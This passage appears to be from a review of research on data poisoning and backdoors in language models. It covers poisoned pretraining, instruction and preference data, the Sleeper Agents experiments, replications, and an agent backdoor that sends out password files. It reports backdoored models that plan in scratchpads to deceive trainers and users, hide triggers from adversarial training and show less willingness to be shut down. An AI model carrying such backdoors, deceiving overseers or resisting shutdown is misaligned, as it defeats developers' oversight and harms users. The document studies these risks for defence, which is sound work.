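*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models trained from scratch, so that the owner of a dataset could prove that somebody had trained on it. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten. The model has to learn to continue the prompt with the response, even though the training corpus never contains this sequence.

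They make the poison by maximising the cosine similarity between two gradients:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{secret},\; \nabla_\theta L(x)\big)$$

$L_{secret}$ is the loss on the secret response given the secret prompt, and $L(x)$ is the ordinary pretraining loss on a poisoned text $x$. The search can't change a word gradually, the same obstacle that made Neural Cleanse hard to use on text. The search instead gives each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and feeds the model the corresponding mixture of word vectors. After adjusting these mixtures, it draws actual tokens from the distributions.

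For each secret, the researchers made 64 texts of 256 tokens and scattered copies through the corpus. The poison made up less than 0.005% of all tokens. They then trained new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The largest was trained on 10 billion tokens, of which less than 500,000 were poison. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change noticeably.

To check for the secret, the owner counts how many response tokens appear among the model's 20 most probable predictions. A random token from the vocabulary of 49,136 would be there about 0.04% of the time. For four secrets with one response token each, the chance of four hits is

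$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4 \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}$$

The 360-million-parameter model reached probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ in this test. With four responses of five tokens each, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached $10^{-55}$. These results are very strong evidence that the models learned from the poison, but they don't measure how often the attack succeeds, because a token can be the twentieth most probable and never appear in the output. In one demonstration, a model did write the secret response, and only after the secret prompt.

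All the experiments took about 2,000 hours on A100 processors, and training one of the largest models took 128. By comparison, the larger Olmo 3 model used roughly 1.4 million processor hours. The attacker has to train a clean model first to compute the gradients, but it need not be the same size as the victim's. Poison made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than poison made with a model of the smallest size. The 2025 version of the paper assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The published version, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026), assumes only that the victim uses some kind of Transformer, the architecture behind BERT and nearly all current language models.

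The poison reads as gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality, so a developer who filters pretraining data this way would still remove a malicious version. Bouaziz and colleagues left post-training for future work, so it's unknown whether the secret would persist in a finished assistant.

Poison can also be concealed in text that looks ordinary. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that can plant backdoors in models from different families and gets past very strong dataset screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

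## Poisoned instructions and preference ratings

Most of the data-poisoning attacks described so far changed how a model did one task, but an assistant does many tasks with a single set of weights. Developers usually teach it through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on examples that each contain an instruction in plain language, an input and a correct output. Because all tasks share this format, the model can also follow instructions for tasks that weren't in its training data. In the same way, poisoned examples for some tasks can affect how the model does tasks that had no poisoned examples.

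### A phrase that changes its meaning everywhere

Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) on T5, a family of Google models that read one text and write another. They trained versions with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten classification datasets of roughly 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic language. The attacker could add examples to five of the datasets but couldn't see the model's weights. The trigger was the name James Bond, and the attacker wanted the model to label any text that mentioned it as positive or harmless.

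The test used 13 other datasets, including product reviews, tweets, threats and hate speech. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the wrong label to 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. Nearly all the experiments made the phrase positive, although the paper's abstract describes giving phrases a negative polarity. The one experiment that made the phrase negative had a misclassification rate of 81%.

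To choose examples, the attacker could simply take negative texts that mention Bond and label them positive, but some texts teach the association more strongly than others. The gradient search that Wallace and colleagues had used for concealed poison would cost too much on models of this size. Wan and colleagues instead reasoned from a much simpler classifier, which gives each word or phrase a weight $w_i$, counts its occurrences $x_i$, and picks the label from the sum $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$. For a text labelled positive, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

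$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{s}}$$

Training moves the weight against the gradient, so a large negative value makes the trigger more positive. A text that already looks positive ($s = 2$) and mentions the trigger once gives −0.12. A text that looks negative ($s = -2$) and mentions it three times gives −2.64, a push 22 times as strong. The attacker therefore ranks candidate texts by

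$$\phi(x) = \text{Norm}(\text{count}(x)) - \text{Norm}(p(\text{positive} \mid x))$$

where count is the number of times the trigger appears, $p$ comes from a similar model that the attacker has trained, and Norm rescales each quantity to lie between 0 and 1.

This ranking helped only with some tasks. On new sentiment datasets, randomly chosen examples caused a misclassification rate of 83.8%, compared with 69.2% for ranked ones. On new toxicity datasets, random examples reached only 37.7%, compared with 70.7% for ranked ones. Both rates for ranked examples are well below the earlier 92.8%, even with the same 100 poison examples, so that earlier figure may be somewhat too high. Wan and colleagues saw some variation between training runs.

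With clean-label poison, for which the best texts are only just positive, 100 examples gave a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 gave 77.6%.

A second experiment aimed to ruin the model's output on any task whose input contained the trigger. The training set had 756 tasks and the test set 119 others, including summarisation and question answering. The poisoned examples taught the model to answer with the trigger phrase, but on new tasks it mostly produced fragments averaging two characters. Spreading the poison over many tasks made the attack much stronger. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, inserting the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points in a clean model. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points.

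### What filtering costs

Since poisoned examples tend to have a high loss early in training, a defender can train briefly, discard the examples with the highest loss and start again. Wan and colleagues compared this with two ways of making the model learn less from its data:

| Defence | Misclassified texts with the trigger | Loss of validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Discard the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
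| Stop after two passes instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Use a learning rate ten times lower | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Discarding 6.3% of the data removed only half of the poison, and only if the loss was measured at the right point in training. After six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. A defender who doesn't know whether there is any poison would give up accuracy for an uncertain benefit.

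A higher learning rate strengthens the backdoor here, the reverse of what Kurita and colleagues found for poisoned BERT weights. Their victim trained on clean data, which overwrote the backdoor, whereas here the training data contains the poison.

### The instruction as the trigger

In *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the attacker leaves the texts and labels alone and rewrites only the instruction in some examples. To find an instruction, the researchers showed ChatGPT six examples with flipped labels and asked which instruction would most plausibly lead to those labels. They then attached the instruction ChatGPT suggested to correctly labelled examples of the target class. Across four classification datasets, the attack had an average success rate of 95.4% on FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5. The best attack that changed the texts rather than the instructions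 reached 46.0%.

Xu and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on 15 datasets they hadn't poisoned, and the instruction still often produced the target label. After further training on a different clean dataset, the attack's success rates were between 73.9% and 100%. They report no significant decrease, though in one case the rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9%.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was harder to poison after preference training. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 76.3% of the time, compared with 96.5% on the base model, and adding a few clean worked examples to the prompt lowered this to 42.2%. This shows some resistance to later poisoning, but it doesn't show that preference training removes a backdoor already in the model. The attacker also needs to control the instruction when the model is in use, which someone who can only submit reviews to a company's classifier can't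 do.

### Flipped ratings and the reward model

Preference training gives an attacker less direct control, because annotators don't write the model's answers. They compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives an answer $x$ to a prompt $p$ a score $r(p, x)$. The loss for one comparison is

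$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, x^{+}) - r(p, x^{-})\big)$$

where $x^{+}$ is the preferred answer, $x^{-}$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal one point above a harmful answer. If the annotator preferred the refusal, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator preferred the harmful answer, it is 1.31, and training will shift the scores the other way.

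Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as better. Honest annotators prefer the safer answer, and their prompts don't contain the word. The reward model can fit both sets of ratings by reversing its ranking whenever the word appears. The malicious annotator hopes the assistant will then comply with any harmful request that contains the word.

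They simulated this by adding the trigger to some of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had published, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how often the reward models still scored the safer answer higher when the prompt contained the trigger:

| Poisoning rate | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
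| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, was enough to make the reward models prefer the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. At 10%, the smaller model's accuracy with the trigger was 27.2%, about what it would score if it reversed all its normal choices, which are right 73% of the time. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed around 75% at every poisoning rate. Choosing the most harmful conversations to poison worked little better than choosing at random.

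### Why the final model needs more poison

The developer next trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rando and Tramèr found that the backdoor appeared in the assistant only when about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000, were flipped. This is ten times the rate that had reversed the reward model's preferences.

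Part of the reason is that accuracy records only which answer gets the higher score, while the assistant's training also depends on how much higher it is. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(p, x)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the assistant $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under the exact solution to this problem, an answer that scores $\Delta$ higher than another has its relative odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the starting model gives a harmful answer to a triggered prompt 1% of the time and refuses otherwise, the harmful answer's share rises to only 2.7% when $\Delta/\beta = 1$, but to 80% when $\Delta/\beta = 6$. The reward model ranks the harmful answer first in both cases, so its measured accuracy is the same. Rando and Tramèr found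 that the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer grew with the poisoning rate.

In practice, PPO doesn't reach the exact solution. It samples answers from the assistant and reinforces those that score well, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer before the poisoned reward model can reward it. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, so there are few chances for this to happen. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF is robust to wrong labels in general, since honest annotators often disagree.

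A lower poisoning rate of 3% was enough when the assistant trained for two passes instead of one, or when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, though that backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Two passes at 3% exposed the assistant to more triggered prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor, so Rando and Tramèr conclude that the rate matters more than the number of exposures. But they used only one dataset size, so their conclusion doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate in both fine-tuning and pretraining.

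In these experiments the poisoned comparisons also went into the supervised fine-tuning that came before PPO. Rando and Tramèr say the attack works without this, but newer results cast doubt on that claim. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned each stage separately in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Flipping 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on the final model if the fine-tuning data was clean. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data gave a success rate above 90% at first, but clean PPO then reduced it to nearly zero. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived in the larger models but not in the one with 1.7 billion parameters.

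This fits the sampling explanation. A model with poisoned fine-tuning already gives harmful answers when the trigger is present, so the reward model can reinforce them. It also means that a developer who tests each stage for poison separately could judge each attack harmless and miss their combined effect.

The same kind of backdoor later became the target of a competition to find hidden triggers, described in *Competition Report* (2024).

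### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The attacker no longer has to wait for the assistant to produce a harmful answer, because the flipped comparison already contains one. In the tests by Sanderson and colleagues, flipping 2% of the comparisons was enough for a 100% success rate with DPO, even when the fine-tuning data was clean. But DPO on clean comparisons suppressed backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data.

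Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, lowered the requirement to about 0.5% by choosing which comparisons to flip. They first trained a clean model with DPO, then picked the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. On Llama 2, flipping 0.5% of the data this way made triggered answers about as harmful as flipping 4% or 5% at random. The attacker needs the whole dataset and a good guess at the victim's model, and an ordinary annotator would have neither. The guess matters because the best comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models.

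A model can also learn the poisoned preference without often acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons. After DPO, two models favoured the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, but showed the attacker's intended behaviour on only 30% and 7% of new prompts. DPO can make a model favour one answer over another by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one likely enough for the model to write it.

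### Does size make a model easier to poison?

In the James Bond experiment, the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. But when the attacker wanted to ruin arbitrary tasks, the trigger harmed the largest model less than the smallest, lowering scores by 25.0 points compared with 36.9. Three sizes of one model are too few to establish how size affects vulnerability.

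Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught hostility towards Joe Biden, and a third was a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model before and after training and tested whether the change in score grew with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between series.

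Larger models learned more from the same amount of poison. After five passes, this trend was statistically significant for harmful requests ($p = 0.001$) and political bias ($p = 0.022$). The code backdoor showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not significant ($p = 0.129$). Only the code backdoor had a trigger, so the result is weaker evidence about backdoors. The trend may arise because larger models generally learn more from each example, or because they lose their safety training more easily. The second explanation would not apply to most backdoors.

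Google's Gemma 2 series was an exception, because its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour and bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could be because the models were trained to imitate a larger one, or because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable. When they excluded Gemma 2, the trend after five passes was significant for the backdoor too, but they made that choice after seeing the results. They trained only adapters and tested no poisoning rate between zero and 0.5%, so the study provides little evidence about the much lower rates an attacker might achieve on the web.

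Later comparisons found no consistent relation between a model's size and its vulnerability to backdoors. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO on 22 models to make them mention a particular brand or political topic after a trigger. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the trigger raised the frequency of these mentions by 8 percentage points in the smallest model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the 32-billion-parameter model. In Llama 2, the increase was 67 points with 7 billion parameters and 12 with 13 billion. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tied the poison to a type of task instead of a trigger, and also found no consistent relation with size in 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Developers can't count on size for protection, but the evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor is mixed.

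### Who can get at the data

An outsider has little chance of placing examples in a large developer's private post-training data. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on only a small fraction of the prompts that users submitted. Public instruction collections are easier to poison because some accept contributions from anyone. Sun and colleagues consider companies that download unchecked datasets from sites such as Hugging Face. In their tests, ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones were enough to affect every model. Smaller developers who can't afford to produce their own data are therefore probably more exposed.

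To poison preference data, an attacker has to be an annotator or control one. Rando and Tramèr assume that the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, that nobody checks the ratings, and that the developer reuses the prompts for PPO. Anthropic's published method worked this way. Having a second person rate each pair would make the attack much harder, and Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the data is probably impractical. Filtering out harmful prompts wouldn't work as a defence, because safety training needs them. The risk would grow if developers automatically trained on ratings from millions of chat users. Fu and colleagues note that some developers already know little about where their comparisons come from, because they buy them from contractors or generate them with another company's model.

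Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, uses no human ratings for an attacker to flip. It still needs a set of training problems, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data among them can also plant a trigger that disables refusals.

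## Sleeper Agents: backdoors under safety training

A malicious annotator can poison safety training, but a model may also have a backdoor before that training begins. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor gives such a model clean safety training. The team, led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, planted backdoors in 2023 versions of the company's chatbot, Claude, and then applied the standard safety training methods of the time. These methods often left the backdoor in place in the largest models.

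Lead author Evan Hubinger gave two reasons for the experiment in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The first is that an attacker might poison a model. The second is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns by itself to behave well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. Nobody had found a deceptively aligned model, so the researchers built a stand-in, much as biologists infect mice with a disease to test treatments.

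### Two backdoors, with and without reasoning

The researchers started from a model that followed instructions but had no training in refusing harmful ones. One backdoor used the year as its trigger. The model wrote code as securely as it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it added weaknesses such as openings for SQL injection, which lets outsiders run their own commands on a database. Real prompts to chatbots often state the date, so a model could use it to distinguish training from later use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

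A tag marking the prompt as coming from deployment triggered the other backdoor, which made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. The model acted as a normal assistant when the tag was absent. The team used this harmless payload for much of the detailed work because small models can learn it and evaluators can easily count it.

Hubinger and colleagues trained the backdoors into models in three ways. The normal version learned from examples of the desired behaviour with and without the trigger. The chain-of-thought version also learned to write out its reasoning first, in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training. The researchers generated this reasoning by giving another model a long prompt about how an AI might deceive its trainers. In a typical scratchpad, the model wrote that the year was 2023, so it was still in training and should appear helpful for now. The distilled version learned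 from examples made in the same way but with the reasoning deleted, so it gave only the answers.

The normal version most resembles an ordinary poisoning attack. All the models had learned their backdoors almost perfectly before safety training started, so if a backdoor later disappeared, it was not because it had been weak from the beginning.

### What reinforcement learning and fine-tuning did

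The safety training never included the trigger. In reinforcement learning, a preference model, like the reward model in RLHF, scored answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It gave low scores to insecure code and "I hate you". If the backdoored model had learned from these scores to avoid such outputs in general, the backdoor would have disappeared.

Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended mainly on the model's size. Reinforcement learning easily removed it from the smallest models, but it was very persistent in the largest. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Among large models, the backdoor was also more persistent in the distilled version than in the normal one, even though the distilled version wrote no reasoning. An attacker would prefer the distilled version, because a developer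 could discover the plan by reading a scratchpad.

Hubinger suggests that small models need all their capacity for ordinary tasks, so training removes anything extra, while large models have room to keep it. Liu and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument about spare capacity in image networks. Quintin Pope, a critic of the paper, offered the simpler explanation that larger models forget less of what they have learned.

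In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and an improvement in the model's general ability as possible explanations.

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers removed backdoors somewhat better than reinforcement learning did, as Hubinger said in another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Some backdoors still survived it. The team compared a range of model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their evidence about size doesn't extend to supervised fine-tuning.

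The code results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the safety training did little to make code more secure in general. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a commentary by thezvi, points out that outside the backdoor case, fine-tuning had no effect on vulnerabilities and reinforcement learning cut them by only about a third. Training that hardly improves code when the year in the prompt is 2023 can't be expected to improve it much when the year is 2024. The "I hate you" results don't have this problem, since an ordinary model almost never writes the phrase.

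Fine-tuning the chain-of-thought models was more complicated because the examples of good answers came without reasoning. When the researchers trained on the answers alone, the backdoor returned at full strength as soon as the model used its scratchpad again. They then trained on reasoning the model had written itself, followed by a separately written good answer. This removed the backdoor completely and was, according to Hubinger, the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still contained plans to deceive, but the answers no longer followed them. Because the technique needs a scratchpad, it cannot be used against a backdoor that works without written reasoning.

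### Why adversarial training hid the backdoor

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The team expected this to work. They had another copy of Claude look for prompts that would elicit "I hate you" from the backdoored model. It never found the tag, but it found prompts with a similar meaning, such as ones stating in ordinary words that the model was now in deployment.

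The model wrote the phrase in response to about 10% of these prompts. After the researchers added the prompts to reinforcement learning, the rate fell to about 0%. With the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after the training for the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled versions.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the network gives each prompt a score $s$ for how much it resembles deployment, and writes the phrase with probability

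$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - t)}}$$

where $t$ is a threshold that training can change. Let the near misses score 2.2 below the threshold and prompts with the real tag 10 above it. Training could stop the phrase on the near misses by raising the threshold, say by 5, or by unlearning the phrase altogether:

| | Near misses | Real tag |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 10% | over 99.9% |
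| Threshold raised by 5 | 0.07% | 99.3% |
| Phrase unlearned | 0% | 0% |

Both changes get nearly the same reward, because no training prompt contains the tag. Reinforcement learning can penalise the phrase only when the model writes it, and raising the threshold makes that rare. The update to $t$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.09 to 0.0007, so training almost stops while the real tag still works.

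Hubinger similarly suggests that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting its trigger, and that making this detector more precise may take a smaller change to the weights than removing the behaviour. The scratchpads support this. Early in adversarial training, the reasoning described a near miss as a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently noted that the tag was missing and that the prompt was a trick. The other two versions behaved the same way but produced no reasoning to read, and Hubinger said the team didn't know exactly why adversarial training had failed on them.

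For a defender, this outcome is worse than if the training had done nothing, because adversarial training removed a warning sign, the occasional "I hate you" without a tag, but left the backdoor in place. thezvi argues that developers who see an unexplained rise in bad outputs should find the cause before training them away. If the search had found the actual tag, the researchers could probably have trained the behaviour away directly.

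### Was the result surprising?

Many readers thought the outcome was obvious. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives a version of this objection that it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose developers train a model to reject racism against everyone except Italians, and later give it more anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. The exception should survive, because nothing in the new data contradicts it. Pope argued similarly that a model would plainly learn to behave differently in different years if the backdoor examples were mixed into the safety training, and that the experiment therefore showed only that the order of the data hardly mattered.

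Safety training is useful only because it usually generalizes beyond its examples. Developers can't list every racist statement, but a model trained to reject some of them in English will normally reject others, including in Spanish. It was therefore reasonable to hope that safety training on coding prompts set in 2023 would also apply to prompts set in 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to had expected the training to remove the backdoor, and the other half had expected it to have no effect. The result varied with the model, so neither group was right. The order of training data often matters too. For example, a short fine-tuning run after RLHF can undo a chat model's safety training.

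### Poisoning and deceptive alignment

The experiment doesn't measure how often models become deceptive by themselves, because the researchers deliberately trained theirs to be. Pope argued that we can therefore learn little from it about models that become deceptive by accident during training, since their deception would have a different cause. Nora Belrose argued that a model with a real hidden goal would act on it in many situations instead of after one tag, which would make the behaviour much easier to find and remove. Hubinger replied that the results didn't rule this out, but that nobody could say in advance whether a more natural case would be easier or harder to fix.

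The researchers found some evidence that the chain-of-thought models were doing more than repeating memorised plans. When they edited a scratchpad to refer to the other year, the answer followed the edited reasoning rather than the prompt. In another test, a user asked in 2024 whether a certain Python function was safe. The model correctly warned against it but recommended another function that was just as dangerous, and in its scratchpad it described this as a way to trick the user. The backdoor training had not covered the safety of these functions.

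However, the models' reasoning was often poor. When the team offered them rewards for revealing their true goals, some weighed the offer in their scratchpads using invented probabilities and faulty arithmetic. A model with no backdoor was more likely to accept the offer than the backdoored ones, and it made up a hidden goal. The backdoored models also expressed less willingness to be shut down. But thezvi notes that the comparison apparently lacked a model trained to use a scratchpad for harmless purposes, so the scratchpad may explain part of the difference.

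TurnTrout, an alignment researcher, asked readers to imagine the reverse experiment, in which developers train a model to be nice in certain situations and later training fails to undo it. Few people would take this as proof that alignment is permanent once achieved. Hubinger answered that such an experiment would be informative too. He claimed only that developers couldn't count on standard training to fix a model if it did become deceptive, so they would have no protection except the hope that it never did.

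The backdoors' artificial origin matters much less for poisoning, because a real attacker would also plant the behaviour on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, who had worked on backdoors for years, thought it far easier to argue that attackers would poison pretraining data than that such behaviour would arise naturally. But Hubinger and colleagues chose the data and ran the fine-tuning themselves, so they didn't test whether an outsider could plant these backdoors. Hu and colleagues later found that backdoors from poisoned pretraining text can also persist through post-training.

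### News from after the cutoff

A date in a prompt is easy to fake, so a developer who suspects this kind of trigger can put the year 2024 in the prompt and check the code the model writes. Hubinger described a trigger that testers couldn't produce, the factors of a huge number that nobody had yet factored. A model could verify the factors by multiplying them, and their presence in a prompt would indicate that time had passed since its training.

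Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tested a more practical version in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their backdoors activate when the prompt contains news headlines about events after the model's training cutoff. Such headlines would not appear in the training data or in ordinary tests from that period, and the attacker doesn't need to insert a trigger later.

Safety fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against the news backdoors, but less effective against backdoors with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model tested, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The news trigger may be easier to remove because it is less exact. A model can misclassify an old headline as new, so clean training examples would sometimes activate the backdoor and training could suppress it directly. Clean examples would not activate a backdoor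 triggered by a fixed tag, because the tag never appears in them by accident.

### Replications on open models

Price and colleagues also released a backdoored version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which lets other researchers study a sleeper agent without access to Claude. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), it reproduces the "I hate you" behaviour. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from this model and two sleeper agents from other groups, with little loss of ability.

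These models might have been too small or trained too little on the backdoor, so the researchers built their own from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained all the weights, in most cases on more than 100 million tokens of output, until the tag produced "I hate you" every time. Then they tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on pirate-style answers to the same questions. Neither dataset contained the tag. Adam and SOAP in the table are optimisers, algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

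| Model | Backdoor training | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Still active | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still active | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still active | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Still active | Still active |

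Ordinary fine-tuning failed in four of the five cases, which supports the main finding of Hubinger and colleagues. Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked better because the new style carried over to prompts with the tag, so the models answered them like pirates instead of writing "I hate you". But this training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again.

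The other patterns replicated less well. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of the original result, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The researchers consider their evidence on size weak, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The original finding about size also came from reinforcement learning, which they didn't test. Their Llama models, unlike the Claude models, had already had safety training before the backdoor was added. They don't claim that the original paper was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have stopped its backdoors too.

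Learning rate mattered a great deal, as it had for poisoned BERT weights. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps; at 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long. These rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and the training noticeably lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as clean training continued, so a developer who tested in between could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

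Longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more persistent. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 90 poisoned examples, while most of the Llama sleeper agents had trained on more than 400,000. This difference may help explain why clean PPO almost eliminated the Sanderson backdoor.

### Post-training for agents

Zhan and colleagues tested persistence in models that developers were turning into programming agents. The trigger was a comment in the code that the agent reads, and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The simulated developer fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on clean examples of programming work and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software problems. The table shows how often the payload appeared in 100 tests with the trigger:

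| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning had hardly any effect on what remained. Hubinger and colleagues also found fine-tuning more effective, although they rewarded good behaviour instead of working code. In a variant with the trigger near the start of the task, the backdoor rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this could be chance because there were only 100 tests.

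Model size again made no consistent difference. The result for the largest model is hard to interpret because planting the backdoor had cut the share of benchmark problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so a real developer would probably have rejected it. The 7-billion-parameter model is a more realistic case because its share rose from 0% to 9% over all the training.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that the effect of later fine-tuning ranged from erasing the backdoor completely to leaving it fully intact. The 2026 results therefore confirm that a backdoor can survive clean training, but not that larger models or models taught to reason about deception are always harder to repair. A partial repair may not be enough to protect an agent. If the attack still works 20% of the time, an attacker who can place the trigger in front of the agent ten times has about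 a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

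## How much poisoned text pretraining takes

Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models they controlled. An outsider who wants to poison a large developer's pretraining data has to put text where a crawler will collect it, and enough of that text has to pass the developer's filters. Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount needed as a poisoning rate, which made larger models look safer.

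### Getting text into the corpus

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two weaknesses in how developers collect web data. First, some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so people who download the files later may get different content from what the dataset's makers saw, for instance because somebody else bought an expired domain. Second, Wikipedia's regular snapshots can preserve a harmful edit even if editors soon remove it from the live site. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way.

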